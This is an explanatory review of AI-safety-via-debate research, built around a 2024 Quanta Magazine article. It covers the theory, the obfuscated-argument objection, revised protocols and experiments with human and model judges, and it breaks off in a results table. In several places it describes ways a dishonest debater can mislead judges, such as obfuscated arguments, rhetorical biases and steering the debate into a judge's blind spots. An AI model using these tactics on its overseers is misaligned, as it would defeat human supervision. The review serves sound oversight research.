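# "Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth": Quanta Magazine's 2024 review of AI debate research and the evidence behind it

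## The article and the 2018 proposal it starts from

*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, an article by contributing writer Stephen Ornes, appeared in Quanta Magazine on 8 November 2024. It is about debate, a procedure in which two AI models argue for competing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides between them. The judge is a person or a model less capable than the debaters. The article takes its question from Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, who asks how anyone can supervise a system on a task that the supervisor cannot do.

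The article's main claim is that two studies from earlier in 2024, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind, provided the first empirical evidence that debate between two large language models helps a judge recognise the truth. Ornes also mentions a later result from Michael's group on debaters trained to win. Ornes is still cautious, listing ways AI judges go wrong, such as favouring the longer argument, and quoting the ethicist Sandra Wachter's objection that, unlike many real questions, the test questions had clear right and wrong answers. The article ends with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, calling the results "steps toward the right direction."

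The claim that debate helps can be tested against two baselines, direct answering and consultancy. In direct answering, the judge answers without hearing any argument. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In many studies, the experimenters assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. Beating consultancy is better evidence for debate than beating direct answering, because consultancy removes only the opponent, while almost any informed speaker may help a judge who knows nothing.

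### Why human feedback may not be enough

Developers align today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. In *AI safety via debate*, which introduced the debate method, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked whether human feedback could still work as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, so a model can earn a high rating with an answer that only looks right.

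Cost is a separate problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but having an expert read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback would be absurdly expensive. Scalable oversight refers to attempts to get around both problems by finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do or check unaided.

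### The debate game

In the 2018 proposal, two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole debate and picks the debater that said the most true and useful things. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible. They train by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs had done. After training, users need only the opening answer. The authors hoped that a model that had always faced an opponent in training would learn to open with the truth.

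The 2018 proposal uses the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. If Alice changed her answer to Hawaii, that would count as conceding, and Bob would win. Neither debater lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each reply attacks the point just made, so the debate follows a single branch of a tree of possible arguments that is far too large for the judge to read.

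The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, but otherwise the same training rewards skilful lying. Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds in each setting as an empirical question, and one of their worries was that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

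Debate grew out of Christiano's work on amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the results into an answer that the model then learns from. In debate, the opponent does the splitting instead, and benefits from finding the part of an argument that is wrong. This helps when the useful subquestions are too hard for a person to think of.

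### What a judge could check in theory

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a program H replaces the human judge and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H receives an answer with supporting evidence x and only has to check it, H can settle the problems in the class NP. Sudoku is a familiar example, since a grid is hard to fill in but easy to check. The answer to q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), which means that there is some x that H accepts.

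In a debate, Alice has an opponent, Bob, and must find a statement x that H still accepts after every possible reply y from him, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange adds another "there is" (∃) and another "for every" (∀). If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, H can judge the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

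One of the paper's own examples, counting prime numbers, shows how such a weak judge can settle such hard questions. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about forty steps they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, and then test whether the last number is prime.

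The result assumes that each debater finds the best possible move at every turn, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. In the example, Bob simply knows which half of the range contains the false count. Irving and colleagues offered the argument only as an analogy, and they knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play would reach optimal strategies.

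### The handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold debates of this kind, so the researchers tested the idea with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The judge was a small image classifier trained beforehand on random pixels from the digits. The classifier alone named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

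Quanta Magazine rounds the six-pixel result and reports it as the judge's accuracy "after six rounds". Each of the two debaters made three one-pixel moves, so there were three exchanges, not six. Ornes also dates the example to October 2018, but the same figures appear in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post published on 3 May with the same title as the paper.

It was a toy test, more simplified than the article suggests. A search program, rather than trained models, chose the debaters' pixels, trying ten thousand continuations for every move with full access to the judge. The revealed pixels were always accurate, unlike sentences in a verbal debate, which can be false. The researchers also decided in advance which side would be honest, so the game could show that honesty has an advantage but not that a debater in training would discover it.

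The two percentages also don't measure quite the same thing. On random pixels the classifier chose among ten digits, while in the debate it compared only the two in dispute. The authors partly made up for this by counting a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits would have succeeded. When they let the classifier choose among all ten digits and let the liar change its claim midway, the honest side won 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. Those results are still better than the classifier's accuracy on random pixels, but by a much smaller margin.

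Finally, these debaters knew more than the judge but didn't reason any better. Irving and colleagues deliberately substituted greater knowledge for better reasoning because in 2018 they had no machines that reasoned better than people on most tasks. In Quanta Magazine's 2024 article, Irving was still asking in what way the debaters have to surpass the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Ornes leaves out the main theoretical objection to debate, although one of the method's inventors helped to raise it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described debates they had run between people over physics problems. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, including evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but one tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument, still worked. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which some step had to be wrong but neither debater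 could feasibly find it.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew to be a product of smaller primes without knowing which ones. The honest debater says that the number has such factors, and offers a mathematical test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could factor the number, which nobody could do. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, so the two positions look much alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might still recognize the dishonest argument in this case, because the two arguments differ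 so much in kind. They did not think so of the physics problems, where as far as they could tell they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

The PSPACE theorem still holds, since an all-powerful debater would find the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, whose computing resources are limited, one can essentially trust only the conclusions that those resources would be enough to verify. In terms of the analogy, debate loses most of its expected power, dropping from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker can also use randomness.

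The objection still stood in May 2025, when the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute set out its plans in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025). The team wrote that there are theoretical reasons to expect that debate and other scalable oversight methods "will not converge to approximate honesty", because in some debate games honesty is intractably harder than deception. Even if the game were fixed, a small share of answers would still be wrong, and the team feared that a sufficiently advanced model could choose which ones. Irving worked at the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, when Ornes wrote the article. He has since announced, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), that he is moving to a new nonprofit.

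### Changing the rules

Theorists have responded by redesigning the game. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one debater writes out the entire argument and the other points to a step that fails. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the written argument must contain every step that a careful human analysis would need, so the debaters can no longer examine one part of an argument without writing out the rest.

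Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to narrowing the debate to one subclaim at a time. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each and does not have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim on which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to settle. If Alice has hidden a flaw that even she cannot locate, she also cannot tell which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and on average she gains nothing by guessing.

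This works only if the debaters have comparable computing power and the same knowledge. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving granted that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob had no defence against. A truthful Alice can also count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not flip when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. Several independent lines of evidence can make an argument stable, but an argument that depends on every step in a chain usually isn't stable. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects even a true claim, which the authors regard as erring on the side of safety.

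Barnes, commenting on the same post, admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscation. For Barnes, the difficulty had always been telling a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and a rule of distrusting both does not solve that problem. An early version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

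The same three, with Brown-Cohen, then simplified the game. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts do not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas prover-estimator debate gave a guarantee only on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better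 on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside.

If a computation is stable, debate may not even need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that a single model and a verifier who spot-checks its work are enough when a small share of wrong answers along the way would not change the computation's result. Li and colleagues point out that this method requires a complete description of the computation at the start. Debaters, by contrast, can break a problem up as they go.

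A judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for any problem debate can solve, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and the other identifies one that does not follow. The judge reads which result is disputed, its value, and the two values it depends on. For a computation of a billion elementary steps, this is about 33 bits. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help against obfuscation.

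For all these protocols, the theorists ask who wins when the debaters already know the judge's standard. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, asked whether debaters who do not know it could learn the right answers from the verdicts. They found cases in which opposing debaters never learn, while cooperating ones would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than false corrections do in ordinary online learning, where a program predicts labels one at a time and receives corrections. In that setting, k false corrections add roughly k mistakes. The researchers constructed debate problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge but on the order of d times k if the judge errs k times, and d can be arbitrarily large.

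## Experiments with people as judges

Ornes repeats a caveat from the 2018 proposal that people tend to believe what they want to hear, which could cancel the benefit of hearing both sides. In a 2019 essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI researchers had to learn more about how people make decisions. In Quanta Magazine's summary, nobody can work out how to set up a debate without knowing how people judge arguments. Their call went largely unanswered, and in 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still wrote in a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that cognitive science had played only a limited role in the development of advanced AI systems. A few experiments have nevertheless used people as judges.

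### Short exchanges between human writers

Ornes mentions a 2022 study in which people took a difficult multiple-choice test while language models supplied arguments for different answers, and the arguments did not help. The article's text does not name the study, but the description fits two that a group based at New York University published that year, except that people wrote the arguments in both. The mix-up may have arisen because the group hoped to train models on such arguments later.

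Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with up to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus for a wrong answer was five times as large. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the quotations marked, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

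The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The order was the same in the other two groups. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments, a weakness Ornes attributes to AI judges.

Since neither writer had answered the other, the group then added a round of rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant.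 Poorly written arguments are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of them above seven out of ten on average.

The design suggests better explanations. Judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the writers less. Judges could not ask questions, and nobody could reply to a rebuttal, so a writer risked little by making a misleading claim in one. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey after the one-turn experiment said they distrusted the arguments, and some of these judges had stopped reading them.

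### Skilled debaters and a hidden text

A year later, researchers at the same university changed all of this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Ornes interviews Julian Michael, the study's joint lead author, but doesn't mention the study. It again used questions from QuALITY, but only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw just their arguments and the passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to continue for a small deduction in points. Debaters therefore never knew which round would be the last, so an opponent might get the chance to answer any lie.

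Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from the university's debating team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed, on average, only 3.5% of the story.

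Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the mistakes in debates, and in 33% the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after a change of mind. Obfuscated arguments caused no significant trouble, though a short story gives a debater less material for one than a physics problem does.

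The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right more often if it defended a wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues inferred that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. That would be a strong argument for debate, but the evidence is thin because neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the results with human debaters. Model debaters did help human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the Anthropic study that Ornes reports.

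The comparison between debate and consultancy is also flawed. The team collected debates from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months, which the researchers could only partly control for. The experiment also left open what happens when a judge already believes something false, which matters more for the caveat about wishful thinking. Few people care what happens in an obscure science-fiction story, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

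### Judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, took up that question with 507 online participants. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to assume that American policy in the 1970s promoted exploratory research on them, when in fact it restricted an existing market. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment relied on a capability gap, meaning that the debaters were better at the task than the judges, rather than on text hidden from the judges.

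Judge accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In consultancy it did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is direct evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the 16-point gain overstates the effect. Judges chose between two answers, and the debate group by chance started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy towards 50%. The consultancy group was already near 50% and would not have gained in this way. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues recorded, although their judges had quotations they could trust and could question the debaters.

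Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. Some participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Of these, 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The later figure did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0). They note that it was nearly the same as the accuracy of judges who were asked about the debated statement. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with anything from very little transfer to complete transfer.

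Judges' more confident verdicts were more likely to be correct. When the researchers pooled the judges from several experiments and kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Judges in the 2023 study also did better when they were sure, but they were overconfident. Those who were at least 95% certain were right 88% of the time.

The same debates gave mixed results with eight AI models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Three small open models also got worse, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to teach them.

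To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. However, these models were following an instruction to hold a belief, and the prompt also told them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict. Their title overstates the findings, since some models did correct their judgments.

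### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

Carro and colleagues did not instruct either debater to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective puzzles with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The researchers then had one side's speeches rewritten to anchor the judge on an early claim, include logical fallacies, use professional jargon, or run longer. They applied each technique equally often to the truthful and false sides. Including the four originals, this made 68 debates.

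Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if it used a technique. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, because few participants saw each one.

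The researchers had tested the rewritten debates on six language models and kept only those where at least one model changed its verdict in the intended direction and none moved the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already known to work on at least one model. They are a poor guide to ordinary debates, but perhaps a fair one to debate as a training method, since training also selects whatever wins. The longer speeches are a less clean test than the rest because they included an extra supporting reason, which a judge could rationally give weight to.

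Speaking order made an even larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, and there were only four stories, so the truth may have been easier to see in the two where the truthful side spoke first. Only 30% of the participants who judged a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used a technique. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the technique may have protected them, or they may have been more willing to suspect a side they had already voted against.

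The experiment had no condition without a debate, so it cannot show whether an opponent's replies weakened the manipulation or whether the same rhetoric would have moved judges further in a consultancy. The models used the techniques because the researchers told them to, so the study does not show that debaters would learn them from training.

These findings are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues, whose participants judged debates between equally equipped opponents and on average moved towards the truth. Liu and colleagues measured what happens when one side gains a rhetorical advantage. They gave that advantage to truth and falsehood equally often, so its effects on overall accuracy largely cancelled out. A judge can learn something from most debates and still be easily swayed in any one of them. If an effect of 8.6 percentage points carried over to the debates about science,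 a manipulative liar would reduce accuracy from 57.6% to about 49%, which is roughly chance.

The 8.6-point average combines truthful and false speakers, so it doesn't show whether such techniques help liars more than honest debaters, which is the important question for training. If the techniques help both equally, self-play would make debaters more manipulative without necessarily producing wrong verdicts.

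### Systematic errors and varied juries

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's errors more easily when they are predictable than when they are random. At a workshop in March 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in their judges, according to the organisers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues discuss at length. In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, the debaters influence which small claim the judge has to settle. Even if the judge is right about 95% of such claims, a dishonest debater needs only to steer the argument into the other 5%. The reliability of the debate therefore depends on how the judge does on the worst claim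 a debater can reach, whereas experiments that assign the statements in advance, as Carro and colleagues' did, measure the judge's average performance.

The proposed remedy is a jury whose members have different biases. If three judges each independently err 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time, or about 13% with seven judges. If the judges all err on the same questions, adding more does not lower the error rate. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda based partly on questions from Irving and Askell's essay, includes the question of whether pooling verdicts, weighting them by confidence or letting judges talk to one another would improve supervision.

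Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts into group votes, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both). Most of that improvement came from the debates. The judges in these groups were already right 61.3% of the time as individuals, so voting added about one point and weighting about four. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups that talked after the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

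Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because the outvoted judge tended to give way. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, as the theory of varied juries would predict. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the personalities from that of using several models. The researchers did not test voting without discussion on mixed panels, although independent votes by judges with different biases would test the remedy most directly.

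## Experiments with language models as judges

The two 2024 studies at the centre of Ornes's article rely mainly on language models as judges, which work faster and cost less than people. Ornes also cites a different method that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) call "debate" in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In this method, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree. There is no judge and the copies don't compete, so the accuracy gains show that models can improve their own answers, but not that a weaker judge can supervise stronger models.

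### A story the judge cannot read

In February 2024, Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Ornes credits the paper to Anthropic. Four of its ten authors worked there, but none of the three lead authors did. One of the four, Ansh Radhakrishnan, had already reported promising results with model debaters and judges in 2023, so the paper was not quite the first evidence of its kind.

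Like Michael and colleagues, the researchers gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously, with at most 150 words each per round. A consultant got 300 words, so that judges read about the same amount in both conditions. Software again marked verified quotations, and the researchers told the judge to trust no others. To strengthen the debaters, they used best-of-16 sampling, in which a model wrote sixteen versions of each argument and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

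With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% when it answered alone. It scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% alone. The 60% comes from a separate run with different questions, so the 28-point gain over answering alone is approximate. The advantage over consultancy is better supported, because the same 21 people judged both conditions on the same 47 questions (p = 0.001 when they only read transcripts). Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

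Quanta Magazine reports the 76% and the 54% but misdescribes both. According to the article, the debaters "had been trained specifically to be persuasive", but the researchers only selected among arguments that an existing model had written. The article gives 54% as the result of "debate-free tests", which most readers will take to mean that the judge had no help, but that figure is for consultancy.

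Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Because the consultant argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, a judge that always chose its answer would score 50%.

The more important finding for the idea of training models through debate is that the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between twenty debaters, built from four language models, and rated them by whom they beat, as in chess. When two copies of the same debater argued, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating, so skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers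 suggest that models trained on human feedback start out bad at defending falsehoods, so selecting their best attempts improves their false arguments most.

It is less clear how much the arguing itself contributed. The judge was more accurate when it read only the debaters' quotations than when it read quotations and arguments together. It was least accurate when it read arguments without verified quotations. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which quotations helped human readers and arguments added nothing. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became much less accurate after the second. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Debate may have worked here mostly by getting both sides to produce their evidence.

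### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether the result held beyond science fiction. The Google DeepMind team published the paper in July, five months after the first study, although the article says two. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced each question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

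In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the debaters and the judge saw the same material, so they could differ only in capability. Those six tasks covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions, general knowledge and, in one task, questions about images.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Compared with direct answering, the results depended on the judge and on whether there was an information gap:

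| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden article | Debate against direct answering, same text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

The difference was not significant on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Every judge did best when it could read the hidden article.

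Ornes summarises the study as showing that "debate always led to more accuracy" across all tasks and set-ups. That is true only when debate is compared with a consultant whose answer the researchers had assigned. Compared with a judge working alone, debate often made no difference to accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They wrote that a clear win over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one. Ornes partly corrects this summary a few paragraphs later by quoting Kenton, who says that debate may fail to beat simple baselines on some tasks.

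An appendix to the first study contains the same warning. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself and had the same information as the debaters, it did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than it did alone with the best ordinary prompting method. Claude 2 did not benefit from debates between GPT-4 models either.

One reason may be that a judge can fail to use the right objection even when a debater raises it. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In eleven, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case. The researchers also suspect that developers train models to answer questions rather than weigh arguments, and that some training in judging would help.

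Persuasiveness mattered less than in the first study. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate on tasks with an article hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend on other tasks. Selecting the best of four arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. The team considered this a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, since such selection is an easier way to approximate training.

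### When the debater picks its own answer

In practice, nobody would assign an AI adviser the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also examined "open" versions of both methods, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defends the answer it would have given by itself. They selected the cases that fit from consultancies and debates they had already run, although the article describes this as letting models choose their side. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

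Judges who heard only a consultant mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent caught wrong answers much more often, but they rejected more right ones too. Because most of the answers were right, overall accuracy did not improve. On tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate, which is another exception to Quanta's "always".

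Average accuracy is a poor guide here, though. A judge who accepted everything would be right 88% of the time on the questions with a hidden article, but training a model on its verdicts would reward every mistake the model made. Debate was clearly better at catching those mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight.

### What the debaters have to do better

Irving asked in the article, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the first study, the debaters knew more because they had read the story. A future system might surpass its supervisor at mathematics, planning or scientific judgment, and a researcher cannot create that kind of gap by hiding a text from the judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the core difficulty in designing such experiments. Using a weaker model as the judge gets closer to the real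 situation, but the model may be too weak to reason about the arguments, and its shortcomings may not resemble those of a person supervising a superhuman system.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, looked for the conditions under which a capability gap is enough for debate to help a weaker judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming, logic or mathematics problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After some rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, which is a fairer baseline than a consultant defending an assigned answer.

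The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. Plain accuracy can overstate the ability of a judge who never objects. One who always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 37.8.

| Problems | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
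|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
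| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

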